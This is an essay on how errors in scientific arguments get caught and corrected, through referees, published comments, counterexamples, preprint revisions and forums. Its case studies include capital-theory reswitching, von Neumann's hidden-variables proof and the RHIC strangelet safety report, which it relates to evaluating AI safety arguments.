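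- **Named referees.** Referees stay anonymous during the review. If the journal accepts the paper, it publishes their names by default.
- **Reviewer abstracts.** One referee writes a public account of the paper's strengths, weaknesses and assumptions, which appears beside the authors' own abstract. (The journal now calls these review summaries.) The authors needn't endorse it, but if they can't live with it they can withdraw the paper.
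- **Payment.** The journal has proposed roughly $500 to $2,000 per review, with more for excellent or early reports.

The organisers had already tried paid reviews and reviewer abstracts on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference. They offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and another $100 for writing the abstract. The total, including the abstract, was about $850 per paper, with an average of 2.5 reviews per paper and $300 per review. The journal expects to spend about $3,000 per paper, far less than the $50,000 to $200,000 it estimates a typical American research paper costs to produce.

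An abstract from ODYSSEY shows how a referee's published comments might help readers. The paper, by Demski, tries to define a "fair" decision problem, a notion Schwarz found lacking in "Functional Decision Theory". The referee, Daniel Herrmann, explains the results and warns that the theorems rely on strong assumptions, including that different instances of an agent can recognise one another and coordinate. He adds that the framework suits one family of decision theories better than its rivals, which limits its use for judging between them. Under the usual procedure, only the editor and the authors would have seen these remarks. Readers who see them learn which parts of the argument to test, even if the referee has found no error.

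Nobody knows whether paid referees catch more errors than unpaid ones. When the organisers described the ODYSSEY scheme, they had not yet issued the payments or surveyed the participants. They had noticed that first reports arrived promptly and follow-up replies were slow, but nobody had measured what share of mistakes the referees found. The journal could measure this by sending its referees papers with planted errors, as the *BMJ* did. It also intends to let referees use AI tools, which would make it harder to compare paid and unpaid referees.

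Judging by its home page in late October 2026, the Alignment Journal had not yet published any papers. It listed four under review and had filled three of the nine referee places for them. One of the four is about when an AI trained to an imperfect approximation of human values would cause a catastrophe, a question that nobody can settle by experiment in time.

The journal would never review many of the arguments that companies and governments rely on. It declines evaluations of what a model can do unless they include a theoretical advance, and for now it is unlikely to review work on AI governance or the practical security of AI systems. A company's case that its latest model is safe to release would probably fall outside the journal's scope, because the case would lose its significance once the model was deleted.

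## Comments and counterexamples published after acceptance

If a flawed paper gets past its referees, the journal can still print a *published comment*, a signed criticism of the article, usually with a reply from the authors. Bearpark and co-authors corrected the Potsdam climate study this way. A comment is public, unlike a referee's report. It also differs from a forum post because an editor decides whether to print it, often after consulting referees and the criticised authors. This screening probably removes some false alarms, but it takes months or years.

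A comment on a theoretical paper is strongest when it contains a *counterexample*, a case that meets all of the paper's assumptions but in which its conclusion is false. A critic who has one does not need to find the bad step in the proof, and the authors can't dismiss it as a difference of opinion. But a counterexample only refutes a claim that something always or never happens, so imagined cases of a disaster, however many, don't refute an argument that the disaster is unlikely.

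### Going back to an abandoned technique

In a simple and widely used economic model, an economy's output is a function of its labour L and its capital K, and the interest rate equals the extra output from one more unit of capital. In 1953 Joan Robinson, of the University of Cambridge, objected that K could not be both a stock of physical equipment and the value of that equipment, which economists use to calculate the rate of profit. Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow, of MIT in Cambridge, Massachusetts, thought her objection was unfounded. *MIT and the Other Cambridge* (Backhouse 2014) describes the long quarrel that followed.

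In 1960 Robinson's colleague Piero Sraffa drew attention to an awkward possibility that economists call *reswitching*. As the interest rate rises, firms abandon one production technique for another, and at a still higher rate they go back to the original. Samuelson later devised a simple example, which *A Financial Analysis of Reswitching* sets out as two ways of making champagne. Technique A needs 7 units of labour two periods before the champagne is ready. Technique B needs 2 units three periods before and 6 units one period before. Suppose that a unit of labour costs 1 and that firms pay interest on wages until they sell the champagne. If r is the interest rate per period and R = 1 + r, the costs are

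$$A = 7R^2, \qquad B = 2R^3 + 6R$$

They are equal when

$$2R^3 - 7R^2 + 6R = R(2R-3)(R-2) = 0$$

which, leaving aside R = 0, means at interest rates of 50% and 100%.

| Interest rate per period | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cheaper technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.00 | 8.00 | A |
| 50% | 15.75 | 15.75 | Equal |
| 75% | 21.44 | 21.22 | B |
| 100% | 28.00 | 28.00 | Equal |
| 150% | 43.75 | 46.25 | A |

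When interest is low, A wins because it uses less labour in total. At middling rates B wins because most of its labour comes late and gathers interest for only one period. At very high rates the interest on B's two early units, which compounds for three periods, outweighs everything else. (The rates look absurd, but if a period lasts ten years they come to about 4.1% and 7.2% a year.)

Economists often said that firms choose more capital-intensive techniques as interest rates fall. The switch at 50% breaks this rule if B is the more capital-intensive technique, and the switch at 100% breaks it if A is. A lower interest rate can also reduce output. A bottle takes seven units of labour with A and eight with B, so in an economy that makes champagne at a steady rate, 56 workers produce eight bottles per period with A and seven with B. When the interest rate falls from just above 100% to just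 below, the economy switches from A to B and produces one fewer bottle per period.

### A theorem that fell within a year

Samuelson suspected that reswitching could not happen in an economy where every good goes directly or indirectly into the production of every other, and his doctoral student David Levhari set out to prove it. In *A Nonsubstitution Theorem and Switching of Techniques* (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 1965), Levhari claimed that an economy with this kind of technology, which he called "indecomposable", never returns to a technique it has abandoned. The champagne example does not refute this claim, because champagne is not used to grow grapes. A counterexample had to show reswitching in an indecomposable technology.

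Luigi Pasinetti, who had recently taken his doctorate at Cambridge, produced a counterexample to Levhari's theorem by the end of the year, according to INET's *Economics in a Different Key*. Economists discussed Levhari's proof at a conference in Rome that year, and the journal printed a symposium on it in its last issue of 1966. Morishima (1966) also disproved the theorem in *Refutation of the Nonswitching Theorem*. Garegnani (1966), in *Switching of Techniques*, examined the proof itself and identified "a first flaw" and then "the main error". Two of the other critics, Edwin Burmeister and Eytan Sheshinski, had recent doctorates from MIT, so the refutation did not come only from the rival camp.

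Levhari and Samuelson (1966) retracted the theorem unequivocally in a two-page note in the same issue, titled *The Nonswitching Theorem is False*. Detecting the error took less than a year, and correcting the published record took a little under two.

Levhari's claim was unusually easy to attack. It was precise, so critics knew exactly what would count against it, and they could check a numerical example by arithmetic. They also had a strong motive to look for a counterexample. The same motivated people supported Robinson's original objection, but its meaning was much harder to work out. When Solow tried to read her 1953 article, he told the economist Harry Johnson that he couldn't understand a word of it. Johnson replied that the point was "quite simple" once somebody had removed the "Joan-isms". The two sides exchanged over a hundred letters, and Robinson complained in one of them that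 Samuelson and Solow would not listen. Samuelson conceded her technical point only in 1966, thirteen years after the article. Backhouse partly blames the delay on the complications she introduced in explaining it.

Quick criticism can raise false alarms, even in journals. In the same dispute, Robinson and K. A. Naqvi published what they took to be a conclusive counterexample to a theorem about how many times an economy can switch techniques. Bruno, Burmeister and Sheshinski replied in *The Badly Behaved Production Function* that "a glance at their own example" showed the conclusion to be unwarranted. If the reply was right, journal readers had to wait for a comment on a comment to learn that the counterexample did not refute the theorem.

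### What the refutation meant for capital theory

In *A Summing Up* (Samuelson, 1966), the symposium's closing article, Samuelson made concessions that went well beyond Levhari's theorem. He accepted that lower interest rates may bring lower consumption, and that there is often "no unambiguous way" to rank techniques by capital intensity. But he and Solow kept using production functions with a single quantity of capital, which frustrated their critics.

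This was less inconsistent than it sounds, because Solow had himself argued in 1955 that economists could define a consistent measure of capital only in very special cases. According to Backhouse, he and Samuelson regarded the simple function as a rough device for analysing aggregate data, and thought it ignored many problems, including the one Robinson had identified. The oil shocks of the 1970s then made economists keener to measure productivity than to argue about concepts. Pasinetti, drawing on the same mathematics, wanted economists to abandon the neoclassical approach to production.

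So Levhari had made an error, but the usefulness of aggregate capital was a contested premise. A counterexample proves that reswitching can happen but doesn't show how often. Some economists now argue that it is too rare to matter. Others reply that its frequency is irrelevant, because the amount of capital in an economy still has no definition independent of the interest rate. Somebody who relies on a safety argument can face the same uncertainty about frequency. If the argument claims that a system can never fail and a critic describes a case in which it does, the claim is false, but its defenders can still say that the system almost never fails, and the counterexample doesn't show whether they are right.

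### Von Neumann and hidden variables

Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the probabilities of measurement results. Some physicists hoped to explain these probabilities by *hidden variables*, further facts about a particle that would settle each result in advance. In a 1932 book, the mathematician John von Neumann presented a proof that many readers thought ruled out such an explanation.

The dispute is about one of his four assumptions. Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, state it as follows. Let 𝓡, 𝓢 and so on be any physical quantities, whether or not an experimenter can measure them together, and let a, b and so on be real numbers. Write Exp(𝓡) for the average result of measuring 𝓡 across a large collection of systems. Then

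$$\mathrm{Exp}(a\mathcal{R} + b\mathcal{S} + \cdots) = a\,\mathrm{Exp}(\mathcal{R}) + b\,\mathrm{Exp}(\mathcal{S}) + \cdots$$

This *additivity* is trivial for quantities that can be measured together. But some quantities in quantum mechanics cannot be, and measuring their sum requires a separate experiment.

An electron's spin shows that no hidden variables can satisfy the additivity assumption. In suitable units, a measurement of spin along any direction gives +1 or −1. To measure the quantity that quantum mechanics treats as the sum of the spins along two directions at right angles, an experimenter turns the magnet to the diagonal between them, and the result is always +√2 or −√2. Suppose that hidden variables fix all three results. For a collection of electrons with identical hidden variables, each average equals the fixed result, so additivity requires √2 or −√2 to be the sum of two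 numbers that are each +1 or −1. The only possible sums are 2, 0 and −2.

Bell (1966), in *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics*, objected that there was no reason to require additivity of each hidden state, since hidden states have to reproduce the quantum predictions only when averaged over. Suppose a laboratory prepares electrons with their spins along the diagonal between x and y. The diagonal measurement always gives √2. A measurement along x or y gives +1 about 85% of the time and −1 otherwise, which averages 0.71. The two averages add up to 1.41, or √2, as they should, although the x and y values for any single electron don't. Bell also constructed a small hidden-variable model, with one extra number per electron, that gave the right predictions for every measurement of a single spin.

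Bell accepted the algebra. Von Neumann had stated the additivity premise but had not given a reason for extending it from quantum states to hidden ones. Bell then examined a stronger proof, based on work by the mathematician Andrew Gleason, which needs additivity only for quantities that an experimenter can measure together. Correcting the stated premise had not made the argument sound, because the proof also assumed, without saying so, that a measurement gives the same result whatever else the experimenter measures alongside it. Bell wrote that "the danger in fact was not in the explicit but in the implicit assumptions".

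### Grete Hermann's objection

Grete Hermann, a German mathematician and philosopher, had objected to von Neumann's proof in a 1935 essay, three years after his book and 31 years before Bell's article. She wrote that the proof "stands or falls" with additivity. She pointed out that the rule holds for collections of particles that share a quantum state, but that von Neumann had not shown that it holds for smaller groups selected by some further, undiscovered feature. She said that assuming it did made the proof circular.

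Mermin (1993), in *Hidden Variables and the Two Theorems of John Bell*, wrote that Grete Hermann seemed to have been "entirely ignored". Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, uses her letters to show that leading physicists did respond to her objection. In 1933 she sent several of them a manuscript that contained it. Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg read the manuscript and discussed a joint answer with Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. Von Weizsäcker wrote to her that December, conceding that the mathematics alone could not rule out hidden variables, though he thought there were good physical reasons to reject them. Some of the people best placed to warn other physicists about the proof had therefore accepted her main point within about a year of the proof's publication, but they had little need of the proof themselves, and the concession stayed in a letter.

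Hermann's published essay did not make up for this. It came out in a neo-Kantian philosophy series and discussed von Neumann only in a short section in small print. Her four-page summary for *Die Naturwissenschaften*, a journal that physicists did read, left him out. By then Heisenberg had persuaded her that physicists had no need to look for hidden variables, so a reader wondering whether to look for them would have come away with the orthodox answer. *Grete Hermann* (2008) suggests that Bohr's power helps to explain why her wider work on quantum theory was neglected. That may be so, but where she published and how she summarised the essay could account for most of the neglect on their own.

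In 1952 the physicist David Bohm published a working theory with hidden variables, a counterexample to the popular version of von Neumann's result. Louis de Broglie then returned to a similar theory he had proposed in the 1920s and admitted that he had overrated the generality of the proof. Bell read Bohm's articles that year and concluded that something must be wrong with von Neumann's argument, but von Neumann's book had not yet been translated into English. In 1961 Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker had doubts about additivity when they read the proof, according to *John Bell and the Nature of the Quantum World* (2014). Several people had noticed the weak point independently, but for three decades no prominent physics journal published an explanation as clear as Bell's.

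### Did von Neumann make a mistake?

The case seemed settled until Bub (2010), in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof*, argued that Bell had misread von Neumann's proof. Von Neumann knew that the sum of two quantities has no obvious meaning when nobody can measure them together. According to Bub, he used additivity to *define* the sum as the quantity whose average equals the sum of the other two averages. Since a definition cannot be false, the real assumptions are that each physical quantity corresponds to a quantum-mechanical operator and that sums of quantities correspond to sums of operators. In the spin example, the sum that von Neumann defined takes the values 2, 0 and −2, and the diagonal measurement measures something else. On this reading, the proof shows that any theory with hidden variables must break the link between quantities and operators, which Bohm's theory does.

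Dieks agrees, and adds that von Neumann never claimed to have excluded every hidden-variable theory. Von Neumann wrote that it would be "an exaggeration" to say that his result was the absolute end of causality. He also wrote that quantum mechanics "would have to be objectively false" for any description other than the statistical one to be possible. Bell quoted that sentence but left out the ones before it, which explain it.

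Mermin and Schack are not persuaded, because von Neumann's assumption about operators already defines the sum as the quantity that corresponds to the sum of the operators. Additivity is then a further claim, which can be false for hidden states without changing the rest of quantum mechanics. Von Neumann showed that hidden variables would violate at least one of his four assumptions, but he blamed the two about operators and did not consider giving up additivity.

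They seem to have the stronger argument about logic, since the book contains the alternative definition whether or not von Neumann meant to use it. Dieks has a good case that von Neumann's own conclusion was more careful than its reputation. Neither side disputes the algebra or the consistency of Bohm's theory. A physicist deciding in 1940 whether to work on hidden variables would have needed to know only that the proof didn't rule them out. De Broglie's admission suggests that even an expert with strong reasons to look for a gap in the proof could miss it.

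*Hidden Variables* (2024) again defends von Neumann's analysis, in what it describes as a debate of almost a hundred years. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) quotes Dieks in support of the standard story that Bell exposed the proof as obviously wrong, but the quotation comes from the opening of Dieks's abstract, where he summarises that story in order to dispute it.

### Arrow's theorem and Blau's correction

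A valid counterexample can also leave a paper's main conclusion intact. Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem states that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options into a single ranking for society can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. One condition forbids a dictator, someone whose preferences always prevail. In 1957 Julian Blau showed that the theorem was false as stated. Arrow had required the method to handle every possible combination of rankings for only one set of three options. One person could dictate the order of those three without dictating the rest, and so would not count as a dictator under Arrow's condition.

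The repair was to require the method to handle every possible combination of rankings of all the options, and Arrow restated the theorem in the 1963 second edition of his book. (Le Breton and Weymark's *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains* surveys what happens when economists replace this requirement with restrictions suited to economic problems.) Readers who gave up on Arrow's conclusion in 1957 would have been too hasty, whereas Levhari's conclusion was false. A comment that refutes an argument should lower confidence in its conclusion, but how much depends on how easily someone can repair the argument.

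### Why comments come late

Accidents can delay the publication of criticism. Garisto (2022), in *Quantum Milestones, 1964*, reports that a misfiled manuscript and unreturned mail held up Bell's criticism of von Neumann until 1966. By then, Bell had already published Bell's theorem, which he worked out after writing the criticism.

Editors have their own reasons to be slow to publish comments. A comment reveals a mistake that the journal's referees missed, and the editor has to judge between a critic and authors whose work the journal has already endorsed. If the editor consults those authors, they can object before readers hear of the problem. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* handled Levhari's theorem well, but the subject was prominent and the most famous economist involved was willing to say he had been wrong. Critics of an obscure paper with stubborn authors can't expect a journal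 to hold a symposium on it. Von Neumann's critics had no journal editor to send a comment to, because he had presented his argument in a book.

The reputations of both author and critic affect how a criticism is received. Von Neumann's reputation helped his proof win wide acceptance, and a reader who finds an apparent blunder in a great mathematician's work may reasonably suspect that the mistake is their own. An unknown critic also finds it harder to get a hearing. Hermann's case is imperfect evidence of this, since eminent physicists read her manuscript and took it seriously, but a better-known physicist would have had less trouble getting the objection into general circulation.

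The rewards for writing a comment are small. Finding a mistake can take as long as writing a paper, and universities tend to hire and promote people for original results. If a criticism succeeds, people may also have no further reason to cite it. The index EconPapers lists 37 citations of Levhari's false theorem, compared with 16 of the retraction and 9 of Morishima's refutation, though many of the 37 presumably mention the theorem as an error.

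## Criticism of preprints

Critics of a preprint don't have to wait for an editor's decision, as they would if they sent a comment to a journal. They can write to the authors privately or post a reply paper on the same server. The authors can then post a revised version or withdraw the paper with a notice that explains why.

These changes remain visible on arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, which holds over 3 million submissions. *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable* (Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues, 2026) explains that arXiv adds new versions without replacing the old ones, so readers can compare the first and second versions of a paper and see what its authors changed after somebody complained.

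### The strangelet scare

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine that smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. A letter in *Scientific American* suggested that it might make a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that the collisions might produce *strangelets*, lumps of a hypothetical form of matter. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible". According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), questions about RHIC's safety spread through the media anyway, and the laboratory's director asked the physicists Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Wilczek for a report.

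Ordinary nuclei contain two kinds of quark, up and down. A strangelet would also contain many of the heavier strange quarks. In 1984 Edward Witten suggested that such matter might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless, because it would gather a cloud of electrons and sit in a solid like any other nucleus. A negatively charged one would attract a nucleus and absorb it, which would make the strangelet positive. It could then capture electrons until it was negative again and absorb another nucleus. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, describe how this might turn the whole Earth into a ball about 100 metres in radius.

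Busza and colleagues doubted every condition for a disaster: strange matter would have to be stable, small lumps of it (strangelets) would have to last long enough and carry a negative charge, and RHIC would have to be able to make them. They found the last condition especially hard to believe because strangelets are cold and the collisions are extremely hot. Making one would be like "producing an ice cube in a furnace". One model in their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* yields one suitable strangelet per 10⁴⁶ collisions. With about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions planned over ten years, the chance of making even one was about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. But that figure holds only if the theory behind it is right, and the chance that the theory was wrong was surely far larger. The physicists therefore looked for evidence that depended less on theory.

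### The Moon and the exploding stars

Cosmic rays, fast nuclei from space, have been hitting the Moon for about five billion years. The Moon has no atmosphere to shield it, and its soil contains iron. If collisions like RHIC's could make dangerous strangelets, one might have consumed the Moon by now.

Let p be the chance that a single RHIC collision makes a dangerous strangelet, and suppose that a collision between two iron nuclei at the same energy is equally likely to make one. Busza and colleagues estimated that iron nuclei striking lunar iron would have made about 2 × 10²² p strangelets. They assumed that only one in a million would come to rest without breaking up, which leaves 2 × 10¹⁶ p. Since the Moon is still there, they took this number to be no more than one. Over RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions, the chance of a catastrophe was then at most

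$$2\times10^{11}\times\frac{1}{2\times10^{16}}=10^{-5}$$

or one in 100,000.

Dar and colleagues saw a gap in the cosmic-ray argument. When a cosmic ray hits a nucleus at rest on the Moon, the debris flies off at nearly the speed of light, and any strangelet in it might break up in the lunar soil. At RHIC two beams collide head-on, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest and survive.

Dar and colleagues looked instead at cosmic rays that collide head-on with each other in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would drift until the gas around them formed new stars, which the strangelets would then destroy in explosions resembling supernovae. They estimated that a star like the Sun would have about a 10¹⁶ p chance of containing a strangelet. A typical galaxy has fewer than five supernovae per thousand years, and they reasoned that astronomers would have noticed if strangelets were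 adding more than half that number. This keeps p below 10⁻¹⁹, and the risk from ten years of RHIC below 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million.

### Kent's objections

Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, wrote to both groups and later posted two reply papers. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) shows that the physicists had mistaken upper limits for safety margins. Dar and colleagues had concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". But over 500 million years, a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per decade adds up to 1, so the Earth's destruction could still be more likely than not.

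The first version of the committee's report made the same mistake. It described the supernova limit as "a factor of 10⁸ below the value required for the safety of RHIC". Multiplying the limit by that factor gives a probability of two, which rules nothing out because no probability can exceed one. The report also derived two limits from the Moon, of about one in 10,000 and one in 50,000, and claimed that they left "a comfortable margin of error".

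In a note he added to his paper in 2015, Kent guessed at the source of the confusion. On the committee's weakest assumptions, if a catastrophe at RHIC were nearly certain, the Moon would already have met about 10,000 dangerous strangelets. So if q is the chance of a catastrophe at RHIC, the chance that the Moon would have survived is roughly

$$e^{-10{,}000\,q}$$

When q is close to one, this is so tiny that the Moon's survival seems to rule out a risk that high. But when q is one in 10,000, the result is e⁻¹, or 37%, so the Moon's survival is hardly evidence against a risk of that size. The committee had ruled out only a probable disaster, and a safety argument has to rule out improbable ones too.

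Kent also multiplied the limits by the world's population, then about six billion. The supernova limit allows an expected 120 deaths, and he thought it clear that RHIC would not have won political approval if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The committee's revised limits from the Moon, which are ten times tighter than the original ones, give these results:

| Collisions on the Moon that count as equivalent to RHIC's | Upper limit on the risk | Expected deaths at that limit |
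|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, lower energy | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Gold on iron, lower energy | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Iron on iron, RHIC's energy | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
| Gold on iron, RHIC's energy | None | No limit |

("Gold" here includes all nuclei with more than 70 protons.)

These are not predictions, and Kent accepts that the true risk is precisely zero if current theory is correct. Álvaro De Rújula, who led a panel on the subject at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the global population. Kent replied by comparing RHIC with British policy on nuclear waste, which does not accept a risk above one in a million per year of killing about five people. Scaled up to the global population, that standard would require a risk well below 10⁻¹⁵ per year. People can reasonably disagree about whether to scale it up and how much risk the benefits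 of the research would justify, but misreading the limits was an error whatever one's values.

In his other reply paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), Kent looks for undefended assumptions on which the arguments depended. The committee wrote that the limits from the Moon fail if one insists on both RHIC's exact conditions and a "bizarre" assumption about the speed of strangelets. Kent pointed out that the speeds don't matter if only collisions between gold nuclei make strangelets in significant numbers, because the Moon has too little gold to provide a limit. The argument therefore depends on iron being a fair substitute for gold, which the committee had not shown.

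The supernova argument also had a gap, because it works only if strangelets last until a star forms. A strangelet that lasted between a millionth of a second and a million years would almost always decay harmlessly in space, but one made at RHIC would still have time to begin absorbing the Earth.

The committee thanked Kent and another correspondent, W. Wagner, for letters on this last point. Wagner also raised a false alarm. He suggested that even a positively charged strangelet could grow without limit by fusing with light elements around it. For one example, the committee calculated a fusion rate of around 10⁻²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ per second. (Kent added that a positive strangelet might be dangerous inside the Sun, but somebody would have to send it there.)

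### What the committee changed

In its revised report, the committee dropped the reassuring descriptions and explicitly declined to say what level of risk was acceptable. It also conceded that, on worst-case assumptions, there was "no entirely satisfactory totally empirical limit" on the danger. It now relied on the theoretical arguments, which it had found convincing from the start. Kent had told Dar and colleagues about their mistake by January 2000, about four months after their paper appeared, and the committee's revision was out by September. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) records that the journal *Reviews of Modern Physics* also published a revised version.

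This was a good scientific response, but Kent found much less uptake among the safety report's users. He understood that the US government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the original arguments. As far as he knew, Brookhaven did not seek authorisation again or tell the press that the case had changed. RHIC began colliding nuclei in June 2000, so his reply papers came too late to affect the decision to start.

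In April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original version. *The Black Hole Case* cites the 1999 report at that web address, ten years after the scare. Readers could find the revision on the preprint server, but the server couldn't update copies elsewhere. Retractions can also fail to reach copies of a paper. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) estimates that peS2o, a large collection of scientific papers, contains about 12,000 that journals have retracted. For 79% of a sample, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

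### Later corrections

In a 2005 *Nature* paper, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in arguments like these. People can only find themselves in places that have escaped destruction. Even if most planets had been destroyed, people on the remaining ones would see an unbroken record of safety, so that record can't show that such disasters are rare.

This selection effect most weakens an argument about a different feared disaster, in which a collision makes empty space collapse into a more stable state and the collapse spreads at the speed of light. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees reasoned that, since we exist, no such collapse can have begun close enough to have reached us, and the RHIC committee relied on their work. But if one had reached us, nobody would have survived to observe it. The effect weakens the Moon argument only if the Moon's destruction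 would also have killed everyone on Earth. It hardly weakens the supernova argument, because astronomers can count explosions in other galaxies from a safe distance.

Tegmark and Bostrom derived a limit that avoids the problem. If disasters often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early. Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that such disasters strike a given planet less often than about once in a billion years. The overall conclusion therefore survived, but the new limit came 22 years after Hut and Rees's paper. Although Kent was looking hard for weaknesses, his 2003 critique mentions that paper without raising the selection effect.

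Critics make mistakes too. For twelve years Kent's own paper overstated the committee's weakest limit by a factor of two. The legal scholar Eric Johnson queried the figure, and Kent corrected the preprint in July 2015. He noted that the journal version had the same mistake, so the preprint is now the more accurate of the two. The correction made no material difference to his argument. (His note seems to contain a new slip. It derives a limit of "1 in 36788" by multiplying an earlier one by e⁻¹, but one in 10,000 multiplied by e⁻¹ is about one in 27,000. The digits 36788 are those of e⁻¹ itself.)

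### Lisi's theory of everything

In November 2007 the physicist Garrett Lisi posted a preprint called "An Exceptionally Simple Theory of Everything". He proposed that gravity, the other forces and all the known particles of matter fit together in E8, a mathematical structure with 248 dimensions. Newspapers covered the preprint within days.

Later that month the physicist Jacques Distler objected on his blog that the known particles don't fit. Part of the difficulty is that nature is *chiral*, meaning the weak nuclear force acts differently on left-handed and right-handed particles. Distler and the mathematician Skip Garibaldi turned the objection into a theorem, which they posted as a preprint in 2009 and published in *Communications in Mathematical Physics* in 2010. They proved that, under a few conditions, placing gravity and the other known forces inside E8 always gives the particles mirror-image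 partners that cancel the chirality.

Critics spotted the problem quickly, but about a year and a half passed before the objection appeared as a proof that outsiders could cite. Lisi disputed the theorem's conditions and continued to work on E8. A theorem of this kind shows that certain assumptions can't all hold together, so a determined author can always drop one. The theorem still helped readers, because it showed exactly what a surviving version of the theory would have to give up.

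### What authors admit when they withdraw a paper

Authors who accept that a preprint is beyond repair can withdraw it. The earlier versions stay online with a comment giving the reason for withdrawal. Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) collected these comments in WithdrarXiv, a dataset of over 14,000 papers withdrawn by September 2024. They used the language model GPT-4 to sort the comments by reason and checked 1,620 of its classifications by hand. About 40% of the comments (6,018) cited critical errors in the paper. Another 3,143 described the work as incomplete, and 2,843 described it as absorbed into another publication. Only 136 concerned plagiarism.

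ArXiv had received about 2.6 million submissions by then, so authors had withdrawn roughly one in 430 because of a critical error. That is about nine times the rate for journal papers retracted because of honest error, which a rough estimate puts at one in 4,000. The comparison makes preprints look better at correcting errors than they are, because a referee would have caught the mistakes in some of the withdrawn papers. Vedran Katavić, who studies retractions, makes a similar point in Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine. But withdrawing a preprint is also easier for an author than retracting a journal paper, and nobody has to persuade an editor.

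Withdrawal rates are much higher in two branches of mathematics, differential geometry (8.0%) and combinatorics (4.7%), than in computer vision (1.5%) and machine learning (1.3%). Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that mathematicians have particular trouble validating their results. It could equally mean that mathematicians are better at admitting errors, since a fatal gap in a proof is hard to deny, whereas the author of a weak experiment can usually offer some defense of it. If so, a low withdrawal rate is no reason to trust a field's arguments, including safety arguments, which seldom consist entirely of proofs.

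The critical errors include wrong steps in proofs, miscalculations, gaps in reasoning and false assumptions, but Rao and colleagues don't report how many of each there were. The counts leave out every error that authors ignored or fixed in a revised version, as the RHIC committee did. They also don't show whether the authors found the mistake themselves or learned of it from a reader.

The notices are often too vague for readers who relied on a paper to tell whether the part they used is wrong. One notice, quoted in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025), gives only "some mistakes" as the reason. That study filtered the 6,018 cases, first by whether the comment clearly specified the error, and kept 1,225.

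### More papers for the same readers

RHIC and E8 attracted expert critics partly because newspapers had made them famous. Most preprints have to compete for attention, and the competition is growing. ArXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. She attributes part of the recent increase to AI tools, which make some kinds of research faster. If experts spent the same total time checking preprints in September 2026 as in September 2024, each paper would have received about half as much of it on average.

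On 1 October 2026 arXiv capped new submissions at two per person per month. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. The cap did not reduce the total in its first month, when arXiv received about 42,000 new papers (*Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, Times Higher Education, 2026). One reason may be that the cap applies only to the person who submits a paper. The blogger telescoper (2026) predicted that large collaborations would take turns submitting.

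A cap on submissions could also limit criticism. A reply paper counts as a new submission, so a critic who posts one uses one of the two allowed that month. arXiv restricts revised versions only after the fifth, and then to one a week. The rule therefore makes it harder to post an objection than to respond to one by revising a paper. Few people write more than two reply papers a month, but a prolific researcher may now be less willing to use a submission on somebody else's mistake. Avasthi (2026) objects more broadly that the cap makes the amount of science on record depend on how much time volunteer moderators have, at a time when AI tools let researchers work much faster than before.

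Moderators can at least remove some papers that would waste a critic's time. Since July 2026, authors have risked a year's suspension for submitting unchecked language model output. The evidence arXiv looks for includes citations of nonexistent papers and leftover instructions to fill in the real numbers (CERN Courier, 2026). Such screening detects carelessness, but it would have let through the "comfortable margin of error" in the first RHIC report, which had real references and competent physics.

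## Criticism on forums and blogs

On a forum or blog, a critic can publish a one-sentence objection within minutes, under a pseudonym and without credentials, whereas criticising a preprint on arXiv means writing another paper. Researchers carry on much of the argument about AI risk on forums and blogs, and economists argued about monetary policy on blogs after the 2008 financial crisis.

### How posts get criticised

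LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI, lets anyone register and comment. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the total, called karma, helps determine how many people see them. Votes from members with a lot of karma count for more. Readers can vote separately on whether they agree with a comment, so a well-argued objection can rise even if most readers think it's wrong. The Alignment Forum, a sister site for technical work, admits only invited members, but its posts also appear on LessWrong, where outsiders can answer them. Economics blogs have no shared voting system, and a post reaches a large audience mainly when a well-known blogger links to it.

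Critics on forums and blogs can reply quickly because no editor has to approve their comments. But a writer can ignore their objections and leave the post unchanged, whereas a journal editor can refuse to print a paper until its authors address objections. A lack of critical comments is also hard to interpret, because readers can't tell whether many people checked the argument or nobody did.

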